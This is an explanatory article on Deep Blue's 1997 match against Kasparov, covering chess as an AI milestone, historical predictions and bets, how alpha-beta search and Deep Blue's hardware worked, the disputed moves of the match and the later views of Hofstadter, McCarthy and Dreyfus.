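# Deep Blue, the Unsolved Problems of 2002, and How AI Milestones Are Judged in Retrospect

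## What is an AI milestone, and why was chess one?

Deep Blue was a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, the first match a reigning champion had lost to a machine. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in people. In 2002 its leading researchers still listed speech recognition, computer vision and open question answering among its great unsolved problems. Machines now do all three. In retrospect, these successes raise the questions of which ones marked progress, what they were progress towards, and why so many seemed less significant once they had been achieved.

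Speech recognition means turning spoken words into text. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, reported in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that it worked for limited purposes, such as an airline's telephone line for flight information, but that most people who had tried instructing a computer by voice had gone back to the keyboard and mouse. Computer vision means working out from camera images what objects a scene contains and where they are. The world has three dimensions but an image has only two, and McCarthy thought that programs still represented the third dimension less well than people evidently do. Open question answering means answering questions on any subject, without knowing in advance what the subject will be or where the answer lies. Programs of that time could understand language only in very limited domains, and somebody had to give them an understanding of the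 domain first.

### Milestones and benchmarks

A milestone is a task, such as beating the world chess champion, that people take as a sign of progress in AI when a machine first performs it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For example, a benchmark might have a hundred chess problems with known solutions and give a point for each one solved. Researchers can run a benchmark every year and watch the scores rise, whereas a machine reaches a milestone only once.

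A success of either kind shows at least that a machine did the task under the conditions of that day. It may also show that the method works, which gives other people reason to try it on other problems. Or it may show that the machine has a wider ability, in the way that a good examination result suggests a student knows more than the paper covered. These claims need different evidence. The result of a match shows whether the machine won. Showing that the method is useful elsewhere requires trials on other problems, and showing wider ability requires trials of the same machine on tasks its builders did not prepare it for.

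Allen Newell, another founder of the field, observed in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983) that one could write the history of AI as a geography of the tasks programs had performed, with game-playing, theorem-proving and medical diagnosis as separate areas. He placed the functions that an intelligent system needs, such as recognition, the representation of facts and the acquisition of knowledge, on a dimension "almost orthogonal" to that of tasks. A longer list of completed tasks is therefore not enough to establish which of those functions machines have acquired.

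### Why researchers chose chess

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, made the case for chess before any computer could play it. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that solving it would help solve others, including translating between languages, routing telephone calls and making logical deductions. He considered chess an ideal place to start because its rules sharply define the permitted moves and the goal, checkmate; it is neither trivial nor too difficult; its separate squares and pieces suit a digital machine; and people generally believe that playing it well requires thinking.

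Shannon showed with a short calculation that a computer could not play chess by checking every variation. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities. A game of 40 moves by each side therefore has about 10^120 variations, and a machine that checked a million of them a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A program had to choose good moves without being certain they were best, which looked much like judgement.

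Shannon thought that if a chess machine succeeded, people could either admit that mechanised thinking was possible or choose "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Researchers now use the term "AI effect" for the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

Tournament chess players had also been rated for decades, using a number that rises with good results and falls with bad ones. By the usual formula, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points a game, counting a draw as half a point, so a 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.76. For this reason, *Computer Chess*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, proposed the game as a general measure of how far AI still fell short of its aims. Even if a program had no hope of beating the champion, its rating could be compared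 with the champion's. The ratings also made progress look steady. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* followed the top program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump as large as ten years of ordinary progress, though that list rates programs by their games against one another, not against people.

Checkers and Go also have clear rules, and Ensmenger's history *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) explains the choice of chess largely by the culture around it. Western researchers knew the game, while few people outside Asia played Go. Chess players had a standard notation and a huge stock of recorded games, openings and endgame solutions that were easy to convert into data for a machine. They were also used to playing unseen opponents by post. Above all, chess had prestige. In 1973 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, writing with William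 Chase, called it the intellectual game par excellence and held that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Nothing in the rules of chess supports this claim of wider ability, which rests on the belief that people who were good at chess were also generally intelligent.

### The fruit fly of artificial intelligence

*Drosophila* is the fruit fly that Thomas Hunt Morgan and other geneticists used in experiments from about 1910. The comparison with chess goes back to Alexander Kronrod, a mathematician at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, credited Kronrod with the phrase and guessed that he used it when physicists complained that he was using up precious computer time on a chess match played by telegraph against Stanford University, probably in 1966.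 Ensmenger dates the remark to 1965 and traces its first appearance in print to Simon, in 1973.

Geneticists used fruit flies because they breed within a week or two and a thousand of them fit in a bottle, whereas elephants are far more useful animals but impractical to breed in a laboratory. In a short note, *Chess as the Drosophila of artificial intelligence* (1982), McCarthy called for AI experiments in a domain chosen on the same principle. Chess let researchers compare a program with people fairly directly, gave them many positions in which they could tell whether a program had found the right move, and involved only some of the mechanisms that general intelligence requires. McCarthy considered this narrowness an advantage because AI had proved difficult and it helped to study the mechanisms separately. But it is a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to infer general intelligence from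 a chess result.

An endgame position from Hans Berliner's 1974 doctoral thesis illustrates the experiments McCarthy had in mind. Almost all the pawns are blocked, and White wins by walking the king around them and capturing a black pawn from the far side. Berliner argued that a program looking five half-moves ahead would miss this and play aimlessly, and that programs therefore needed a global strategy. On the morning of the 1989 talk, McCarthy asked competitors at the world computer chess championship to try the position. Every program solved it in three to twenty seconds by brute force, searching great numbers of continuations and using a table to avoid analysing the same position twice. A human player instead notices that Black's king must stay near a dangerous white pawn, so its individual moves do not matter and White can simply plan a route. If White's king starts farther away, so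 that the capture takes 14 moves instead of 10, a program has to search deeper, but the problem is no harder for a human. McCarthy wanted a theory of the human solution, which tournament results do not distinguish from the programs' solution.

By that standard, computer chess had disappointed. McCarthy complained in 1989 that its practitioners were sportsmen or businessmen, who had little reason to publish how their programs worked. In 2007 he compared them to geneticists who had organised fruit fly races and bred flies to win them. Ensmenger agrees that the field produced little fundamental theory, despite hundreds of papers and thousands of programs.

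Others who were there remembered it differently. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy, a chess master, described programmers chatting between rounds and going home with one another's ideas, which he thought was the main reason programs improved every year. Monty Newborn, who organised many of the tournaments, said in Peterson's *Silicon Champions of the Game* (1997) that good ideas passed from one generation of programs to the next while bad ones disappeared. These accounts are compatible with McCarthy's complaint, because competition is a good test of whether a method works but gives nobody a reason to find out why it works.

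### What people predicted before 1997

The best-known forecast came in 1957, in a talk Simon gave to operations researchers, which he and Newell published early the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the wording. Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". They also predicted that in the same period a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or qualitative statements about them. According to the talk, several computers had by then been programmed with the rudiments of chess.

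The ten-year deadline passed in 1967 with no program near the championship, and Deep Blue won thirty years later. Even then the machine did not hold the title, and Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the leading checkers program, described the 1997 match as an exhibition. In Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange about the source of the forecast, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position. That is hard to accept, because every clause of the forecast included the deadline. Simon was right that a computer would one day beat the best human player, which many people had doubted, but it took four times as long as he predicted.

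Levy's bet was narrower and easier to settle. At a party in Edinburgh in 1968, during a workshop on machine intelligence, McCarthy lost a game of chess to Levy, then the Scottish champion, and said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who had recently beaten one of the better-known programs without much trouble, offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary. McCarthy accepted, and Donald Michie, the host, took half of McCarthy's side. Two more computer scientists joined over the next few years and Michie doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250. All four were betting that a program would beat Levy by the end of August 1978.

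The deciding match took place in Toronto that summer, against Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day. Levy made quiet moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program's search, and waited for it to weaken its own position. He called this doing nothing, but doing it very carefully. He narrowly escaped with a draw in the first game, then won the next two. In the fourth he tried sharp tactics, the program's strength, and lost. He then went back to doing nothing and won the match 3½ to 1½. His 70 per cent score corresponds to a lead of about 150 rating points, but Levy put the true gap at 200 or more because he had lost one game by experimenting.

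McCarthy sent a cheque and a letter saying he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force. But the bet depended only on the result, so if Chess 4.7 had won, McCarthy would have collected the money without seeing the intelligent program he had predicted.

Levy's next forecast was a good one. In a magazine column that autumn, Levy (1978) admitted that the match had been far harder than he had dreamed possible, and wrote that a program might well be world champion "within a decade or two". Deep Blue beat Kasparov nineteen years later. Levy lost to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, in 1989 by four games to none, the score he had predicted.

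Experts were still divided in the 1980s. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. By 1989 McCarthy was suggesting that it might happen in 1992, five years before it did.

In 1980, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin established a $100,000 prize for the first program to defeat a world chess champion in a regulation match, with smaller awards for earlier achievements. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories received $5,000 for Belle, the first machine to play at master level, and the Carnegie Mellon University students who had built Deep Thought received the $10,000 intermediate award in 1989. Deep Thought had tied for second place in a field of more than 20 masters and beaten Igor Ivanov, whom Berliner (1989) ranked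 with the average grandmaster in *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*.

Later accounts disagree on what the intermediate award was for. The wiki gives the standard as international master, while the Computer History Museum's *Embedding Software in Hardware* gives grandmaster level, above a rating of 2,400. The condition for the main prize was less open to conflicting accounts. Deep Blue's designers, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane, shared that $100,000 prize in the summer of 1997.

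## How did Deep Blue beat Kasparov?

Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million chess positions a second and scored them with rules that its designers and several grandmasters had adjusted by hand. It was strong enough to be level with Kasparov after five games and to win the sixth after he made a bad mistake. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), list five reasons for the win in their technical paper *Deep Blue*: a single chip that could search chess positions, a system that ran hundreds of these chips at once, a strong emphasis on searching some lines deeper than others, a complex evaluation function, and good use of a database of grandmaster games. Shannon had outlined the basic method in 1950.

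### Searching a tree of moves

A chess program treats the game as a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch leading to a new position, and each reply is a further branch. Since the program cannot follow the branches to the end of the game, it stops at some depth and scores each position it has reached, using a rule called the evaluation function. Programmers usually measure the score in pawns, so +1 means that White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn, and −1 means the same for Black.

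The program then works backwards from these scores, using a procedure called minimax. On White's turn it takes the highest score available, and on Black's turn it takes the lowest, on the assumption that each side will choose its best move.

Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program looks no further. Full minimax would evaluate nine positions. The table shows how a program can choose a move by evaluating only seven.

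| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move to White |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5, +0.3, +0.9 | +0.3 |
| B | −0.1, not examined, not examined | −0.1 at most |
| C | +0.8, +0.6, +0.1 | +0.1 |

The program starts with A. Black's best reply leads to +0.3, so A is worth +0.3. The program then turns to B and finds that Black's first reply leads to −0.1. B can't be worth more than that, whatever the other two replies lead to, because Black can always choose the first. Since A is better for White, the program abandons B without examining the other replies. It has to examine all three replies to C, because only the last shows that C is worse than A. White plays A, the move full minimax would also choose.

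Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the best score White is already sure of, and beta is the lowest score Black can hold White to in the line being examined. Once beta is no higher than alpha, the program can stop examining that line. In the example, alpha was +0.3 when beta fell to −0.1.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had looked first at the reply to C that scores +0.1, it could have skipped the other two and evaluated only five positions. If every position has b legal moves and the program searches d half-moves ahead, where d is even, minimax evaluates b^d positions, and alpha-beta with perfect ordering evaluates 2b^(d/2) − 1. With 30 legal moves and 12 half-moves, minimax evaluates about 5 × 10^17 positions and alpha-beta about 1.5 billion. At Deep Blue's average speed in the match, minimax would take more than 130 years and alpha-beta about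 12 seconds. No program can order moves perfectly without already knowing the best ones, but it can search to a small depth first, then repeatedly search one half-move deeper, each time starting with the best move from the previous search.

A chess program can misjudge a position if it stops every line at the same depth. If the last move in a line is a queen taking a pawn, the evaluation function counts the extra pawn even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Programs therefore keep searching through captures until the position is quiet. Deep Blue also used singular extensions, which searched a line further when one move was much better than all the alternatives. A player with only one good move is effectively forced to make it, and a long series of forced moves can end in a disaster that an ordinary search would miss. In three minutes, Deep Blue typically searched about 12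 half-moves deep along every line it could not prune, and 40 or more along some forcing lines.

### The machine of 1997

Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, 16 to each processor. One processor searched the first few levels of the tree and distributed the resulting positions among the others. Those processors searched a few levels further and passed their positions to the chips, which searched the last levels and evaluated the final positions. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so all 480 together could in theory have searched about a billion. Campbell and colleagues measured an average of 126 million a second during the match, ranging from about 100 million in sharp tactical positions to close to 200 million in quiet ones. Much of the capacity went unused because alpha-beta search often needs the result of one branch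 to determine whether another is worth searching, which makes it hard to keep hundreds of chips busy at once.

Some published figures differ from the designers' own measurements, which are more reliable. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, written soon after the match by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, gives 512 chips and repeats IBM's figure of roughly 200 million positions a second.

The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position. Some were simple, such as a particular piece on a particular square. Others concerned the safety of the king, the structure of the pawns, trapped pieces, or rooks on open files (columns with no pawns). Each feature had a weight, and the machine added up the weights of the features it found. The team set most of the weights by hand, but also used a little machine learning. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher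 who had built a backgammon program that learned from its own games, used neural networks to help tune the function.

The grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time on the machine from August 1996, playing against it and pointing out its weaknesses. In his memoir *Behind Deep Blue* (2002), Hsu discusses one resulting change, which made the machine give weight to files that might open later. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue put both rooks on a closed file about ten moves before exchanging the pawns that blocked it.

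Benjamin and three other grandmasters, Nick de Firmian, John Fedorowicz and Miguel Illescas, also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 early positions with a chosen move for each. When the game left the book, the machine could use a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games, which gave a bonus to moves that strong players had chosen often and with good results. For endgames, it had tables with the correct result of every position with five or fewer pieces on the board, and of some with six.

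Minimax and alpha-beta work for any game in which two players take turns and both can see the whole position. Nearly everything else in Deep Blue was specific to chess. The chips had the rules of chess built into their circuits, and the evaluation features, opening book and endgame tables would have been useless in checkers. The general search method was far too weak to win by itself, because the quality of its moves depends on how well the positions at the ends of its branches are scored. Deep Blue's evaluation came mainly from people who knew chess, whereas AlphaZero, twenty years later, learned its evaluation by playing against itself.

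### The two matches

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game, the first time a world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. He then studied the machine's weaknesses and won three of the remaining five games and drew two, winning the match 4–2. IBM's team redesigned the chip, expanded its set of features and made the machine about twice as fast. Most experts still expected Kasparov to win the rematch comfortably. Schaeffer and Plaat put his rating at 2820, his highest up to that time.

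The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. The dates and lengths of the games come from the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*.

| Game | Date | White | Result | Score, Kasparov first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May | Kasparov | Kasparov won, 45 moves | 1–0 |
| 2 | 4 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won, 45 moves | 1–1 |
| 3 | 6 May | Kasparov | Draw, 48 moves | 1½–1½ |
| 4 | 7 May | Deep Blue | Draw, 56 moves | 2–2 |
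| 5 | 10 May | Kasparov | Draw, 49 moves | 2½–2½ |
| 6 | 11 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won, 19 moves | 2½–3½ |

In the first game, Kasparov gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn to reach the kind of position that computers played badly, and won. In the second, he defended passively while Deep Blue slowly restricted his pieces and won. He had the better chances in each of the next three games but drew them all. In the sixth and last game, he made a mistake on his seventh move and resigned within an hour.

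Kasparov's preparation did not help. He had practised against commercial programs and assumed Deep Blue would have the same faults, so he played slow, cautious chess and waited for it to make mistakes. As Black, he also chose openings he rarely used against people.

### The rook move in game 1

Near the end of the first game, in a lost position, Deep Blue made a rook move that did nothing to delay defeat, and its team resigned one move later. Murray Campbell, one of the designers, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that the machine had been calculating a move to prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second a bug made it play a random move instead.

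In the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, at first dismissed this story as nonsense, but he accepted it when another participant quoted Hsu's memoir. According to Hsu, the bug involved how the program managed its time, and it had also made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training match. Joseph Hoane fixed it on the night after game 1. The story was not a late invention, since Hsu published this account ten years before it became popular.

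The effect on Kasparov is far less certain. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic of the move. In a 2012 book, the statistician Nate Silver suggested that they took it as a sign of very deep calculation and that Kasparov overestimated the machine from then on. Hyatt called this idle speculation and had never seen Kasparov say anything like it. Press reports confused matters further. In a September 2012 article, Klint Finley attributed a refined defensive move that had astonished grandmasters to the bug, but that move came from game 2 and had nothing to do with the bug.

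### Game 2 and the suspicion of human help

By move 36 of the second game, Deep Blue had a strong position and could have sent its queen to attack Black's pawns. Kasparov expected any computer to do so, because programs of the time tended to put winning material first. Instead, Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns, and on move 37 it placed a bishop on the central square e4, blocking the pawn advance Kasparov needed to free his pieces, and he never recovered. He wrote in *Time* after the match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger".

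Eight moves later he resigned, although he could probably have forced a draw. The Independent printed the moves, in which Black brings the queen deep into White's half of the board and lets White capture a bishop. A quiet rook move then prepares a series of checks that White's king can never escape, which makes the game a draw. Kasparov's assistants waited to tell him until lunch the next day, after he had drunk a glass of wine. Schaeffer and Plaat report that he thought for five minutes and then conceded that he had missed the draw.

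People still disagree about whether the position is a certain draw. In *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, a 2017 forum discussion, Tsvetkov argued that White wins in every line and cited a chess program that scored one resulting endgame as seven pawns in White's favor. Another participant's programs scored the same endgame as even.

After game 3, Kasparov publicly suggested that people might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves. He could not see how a machine could find the bishop move, which he thought only the best players in the world would find, and then miss an easy draw in the same game. A limit on search depth explains both. As Schaeffer and Plaat point out, Deep Blue could search deep enough to find the advantages of the bishop move, but the series of checks went slightly beyond that depth. The draw also cannot have been very easy to find, because Kasparov missed it too.

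The machine's log supports this explanation. Hyatt reproduces the part for move 37, with scores in hundredths of a pawn. At the tenth stage of the search, the queen move led with a score of 55. At the eleventh stage, its score fell to 32, and the bishop move took the lead with 37. Deep Blue played the bishop move after about 200 seconds, much less than the 15 minutes that Schaeffer and Plaat reported. Hyatt also gave the position to Crafty. At first, Crafty also scored the queen move highest, but that score collapsed as the search went deeper, and Crafty switched to the bishop move within half a minute.

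The pawn exchange on move 36 took longer to explain. In 2006, Mader, in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, could not get two leading programs to choose it, even after running one for a day and the other for two. By 2015, all the best programs chose it. In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, an article for the chess news site ChessBase, Albert Silver (2015) found that the program Komodo 8 preferred the exchange after about two minutes. Silver also found that the queen move was good, as long as White followed it with the bishop move and did not just take pawns.

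Kasparov also objected to a move in game 5, when Deep Blue advanced a pawn at the edge of the board. According to its log, Deep Blue ranked castling first until the tenth stage of the search, then switched to the pawn move. Komodo and other modern programs also rank the pawn move among the best.

### IBM's logs and the rematch that never happened

Kasparov asked for printouts during the match and complained afterwards that he still did not have all of them. In *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer*, a Washington Post report, Chandrasekaran (1997) wrote that C. J. Tan, who led the IBM team, denied any human help and that IBM had agreed to deposit the logs with a neutral party. IBM later published them on its website. In a comment under Silver's article, Benjamin wrote that he had received copies in 1997 and that IBM had been slow to publish because it did not think many people cared.

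Another reader of Silver's article objected that IBM could have altered the logs before releasing them, and that only testing the machine itself could have settled the matter. This is a fair objection to treating the logs as proof, and IBM made such a test impossible by dismantling Deep Blue. However, Kasparov suspected human intervention because he believed no machine would choose those moves, and ordinary programs have since chosen them without help. Nobody has produced direct evidence of human intervention. Kasparov was slow to drop the matter. *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*, a strategy+business review of his 2017 book, found that the book still dwelt on suspicions of spying and human intervention.

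Kasparov had better grounds for complaining about the arrangements. IBM was his opponent, sponsored and organised the match, and paid the officials. His own games were public, but IBM gave him none of Deep Blue's to study. Price (1998), in *Deep Blue*, a report on a talk by Hsu, relays a practical reason for this in 1996: the team had put the machine together only two weeks before the match. That excuse is weaker for 1997, because the new chips were working almost half a year before the match. Still, Kasparov acknowledged that he had agreed to the terms, writing, "It's my fault."

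Kasparov immediately challenged IBM to a ten-game match under an independent organiser. He wanted the logs of ten practice games in advance and proposed that the winner take all the money. IBM declined and retired the machine. Benjamin said this was because the company had nothing to gain from another match.

Hsu tried to arrange a rematch without IBM. Gasch (1999), in *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft*, describes a talk in which Hsu, who had just left IBM, looked for private backers for a chess card that would fit in an ordinary PC. He hoped to play Kasparov in 2001 or 2002 and gave himself a better than even chance. In January 2000 Hsu published an open letter about the negotiations. According to the summary in Quah (2000), *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov*, Hsu's message was that Kasparov had in effect backed down from his own challenge.

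### The knight sacrifice in game 6

In the last game, Kasparov moved a pawn to attack a white knight before making the bishop move that normally comes first. Deep Blue gave up the knight for a pawn, which left Kasparov's king stuck in the centre and most of his other pieces trapped behind their own lines. Opening experts already knew this trap. The Independent concluded that Kasparov had forgotten to move the bishop. Schaeffer and Plaat also thought he had mixed up the order of the moves, citing the horror on his face.

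Kasparov later gave a different account, which the Chessprogramming wiki quotes. He knew that the sacrifice was strong, but believed that a machine would not give up a piece for a pawn unless it could calculate a definite gain, so he expected the knight to retreat. The assumption was reasonable, since the benefits of the sacrifice lay too far ahead for Deep Blue to calculate, according to Lichess' *Kasparov's ruin*. But the machine took the pawn at once, and Kasparov concluded that the move was in its opening book. His look of horror fits this account as well as it fits a slip of memory. If he was right, the grandmasters who prepared the machine chose the most famous move of the match, which the rules allowed.

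### Which of them was stronger?

Six games are too few to show which player was stronger. Deep Blue's 3½ points correspond to a lead of about 60 rating points, but chance can easily produce such a score. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each game is like two tosses of a coin, with half a point for every head. A given player wins the match with at least seven heads in twelve tosses, which has a probability of 39 per cent. A player rated 70 points below the opponent would expect 0.4 points a game but still win about one such match in six.

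These calculations treat the games as independent, which they were not. Kasparov said that the loss in game 2 left a scar in his memory and spoiled his concentration for the rest of the match. IBM's team could also modify the program between games. Deep Blue won by the smallest possible margin. If Kasparov had found the draw in game 2 and nothing else had changed, the match would have ended 3–3.

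Schaeffer and Plaat did not think the result made Deep Blue the best player in the world. They thought Kasparov had played better chess but failed to take his chances. Deep Blue had also not played a match against any other leading grandmaster, and they thought the style of Anatoly Karpov, the previous champion, might have given it trouble.

Later analysis supports them on the whole, though not in every game. Commentators were sure that Kasparov had missed a win in the fourth game, but when Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, checked their suggestions with the Komodo 8 program, it found a defence to all of them. Deep Blue's log already contained the answer to one. Kasparov's real missed win came in the fifth game, after Deep Blue made a serious mistake by offering to exchange queens. Silver (2015), in *Komodo 8*, found that a rook check on move 44 would have won, but Kasparov retreated a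 knight and the game was drawn. Silver judged Kasparov the better player overall, but by much less than in 1996, and counted few serious mistakes by Deep Blue.

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, was harsher. In his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), he recalled checking the 1997 games with the program Fritz on a laptop while preparing for a match of his own. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when the move depended on deep calculation, and usually chose a slightly better one when it depended on general judgement. Kramnik was shocked and could not understand how Kasparov had lost. The laptop had no special chips and searched far fewer positions, so Fritz's advantage must have come from better software.

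## Did people change their view of chess after Deep Blue won?

Some people did, including Kasparov, but most of the best-known sceptics either had never accepted chess as a test of intelligence or had begun to doubt it long before 1997. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, gave up a clear forecast about chess more than a year before Deep Blue won. The philosopher John Searle never thought a chess machine could show anything about minds, and McCarthy had been complaining about brute force since 1978. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is harder to classify, because he had made two different claims about chess and mentioned only one of them after the match.

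On 12 May 1997, the day after the last game, Dreyfus appeared on the American television programme The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer with another philosopher, Daniel Dennett. Dreyfus called the result a significant achievement in rapid calculation, but thought it had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent in the everyday world, because chess is cut off from the rest of human life. Dennett replied that it was time for the sceptics to start moving the goalposts, and that Dreyfus was doing just that. Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for success after someone has met the original one. Whether Dreyfus or anyone else did so depends on what they had said before the match.

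### Hofstadter's forecast

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a Pulitzer Prize-winning book about minds, mathematics and self-reference, Hofstadter asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone. He guessed that there would not, because a program that good would do more than play chess. He thought it would have general intelligence and moods like a person's, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Soon after the 1996 match, Davis recalled this guess in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

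Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought that Deep Blue had thoroughly disproved this. The machine could only produce extremely good moves. It could not learn or answer elementary questions, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one.

Hofstadter had come to much the same conclusion by February 1996, when he told a New York Times reporter just after Kasparov's win in Philadelphia, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." According to the article, which also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he had once ranked chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit with no upper limit, but now ranked it below them because it lacked deep emotional qualities. He said he would find it terrible if a computer ever produced music or literature of artistic quality.

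Hofstadter did drop a standard, but he did so before any machine had met it. He had forecast that a machine would need general intelligence to play championship chess. When Deep Blue came close to that level with no sign of general intelligence, he accepted that the two were separate rather than call the machine generally intelligent. He also admitted his mistake.

Davis tried to save part of the forecast. He argued that Hofstadter's real subject was the ability to step outside a problem and look at it from above, and that Kasparov had used this ability to find Deep Blue's weaknesses and win in 1996. Davis added that the point would still hold if a later program beat Kasparov. But if a loss would not have counted against the claim, Kasparov's win is poor evidence for it. Kasparov lost in 1997 after again planning his play around the machine's supposed weaknesses.

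Hofstadter's later remarks are not entirely consistent. In a 2013 profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he dismissed Deep Blue with "so what?" because its play revealed nothing about how people play. But in the 2023 podcast interview *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he named Kasparov's defeat as one of the first in a series of "unreachable goals" that machines had reached, followed by Go, translation and even poetry. He had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, and he now thought they might soon surpass it. He did keep to the standard he had set in 1996, however. When machines began to write, he was terrified and wondered whether the human mind was less mysterious than he had believed, rather than deciding that writing required no thought.

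### McCarthy's complaint

Less than a month after the match, McCarthy (1997) published *AI as Sport*, a book review in *Science*. He called the match a major sporting event and the culmination of 22 years of engineering, but he was not impressed by the science. Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computation as a human player, which he took as a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence.

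McCarthy described three things that people do and chess programs did not. People look at only a few promising moves. Early programs did this too, but they sometimes discarded good moves, and from about 1969 programmers relied on faster computers to examine every move. People also notice when a move resembles one they have already rejected in a similar position. An early Soviet program could do this, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times. Finally, people divide the board into regions, analyse each one and then consider how they interact. McCarthy expected that on a board 8 squares high and 32 wide, people would play almost as well as on a normal board, but programs would have too many moves to search deeply. He proposed tournaments with strict limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical machines, so that programmers could win only by having better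 ideas.

McCarthy had made the same general complaint in a 1989 talk, so none of this was a reaction to Deep Blue's victory. At the time, he expected a machine to beat the champion within a few years. In the same talk, he told philosophers who thought machine intelligence was impossible to consider how steadily chess programs were improving. He therefore treated the results as evidence that machines could do more than their critics allowed, but not that anyone understood how people think.

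But his standard had not always included a condition about method. His bet with Levy had no such condition, and he added one only after losing that bet, nineteen years before Deep Blue won.

Many specialists seem to have changed their minds about chess around the 1970s. In Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh says that by then it was clear that the techniques behind strong chess programs had nothing to do with general intelligence, so people decided that chess was not a test of it. If Haigh is right, chess lost much of its standing as a test of intelligence while the best programs were still losing to Levy. Hofstadter's 1979 forecast shows that not everyone was convinced.

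### What Dreyfus had said about chess

According to Dennett, Dreyfus had been sure thirty years earlier that no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus answered that he had put up with this story for 35 years, and that in 1965 he had only reported that no computer could yet play even amateur chess.

That sentence does appear in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. The paper also mentions that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague Shaw in 1960. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) traces how journalists turned this game into a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. AI researchers enjoyed the story too. In 1967 Dreyfus lost to MacHack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The next year Seymour Papert of MIT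 wrote a memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with sections called "Computers Can't Play Chess" and "Nor Can Dreyfus".

In the paper, Dreyfus argued that chess players "zero in" on a part of the board that looks promising or dangerous, then "count out" the moves and replies there one by one. He thought that computers could only count out, and that chess has too many continuations for that to be enough, so programmers would have to add rules of thumb for judging positions. He expected those rules to fail. Whether a piece is in danger, for example, depends on what defends it, who is attacking and what stage the game has reached, and some of those questions depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A programmer who cuts the definition short will get a program that plays crudely, but one who tries to include everything will get a program that goes round in a circle and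 never moves. Dreyfus therefore classed chess and Go as "uncomputable games".

In the same paper, however, Dreyfus wrote that his objection about finite games with fixed rules was only practical, since a computer could in principle work through every possibility. This supports his statement to Dennett that he had always thought computers could in principle play world-championship chess. Martin and Williams conclude that Dreyfus never meant that computers would not play good chess.

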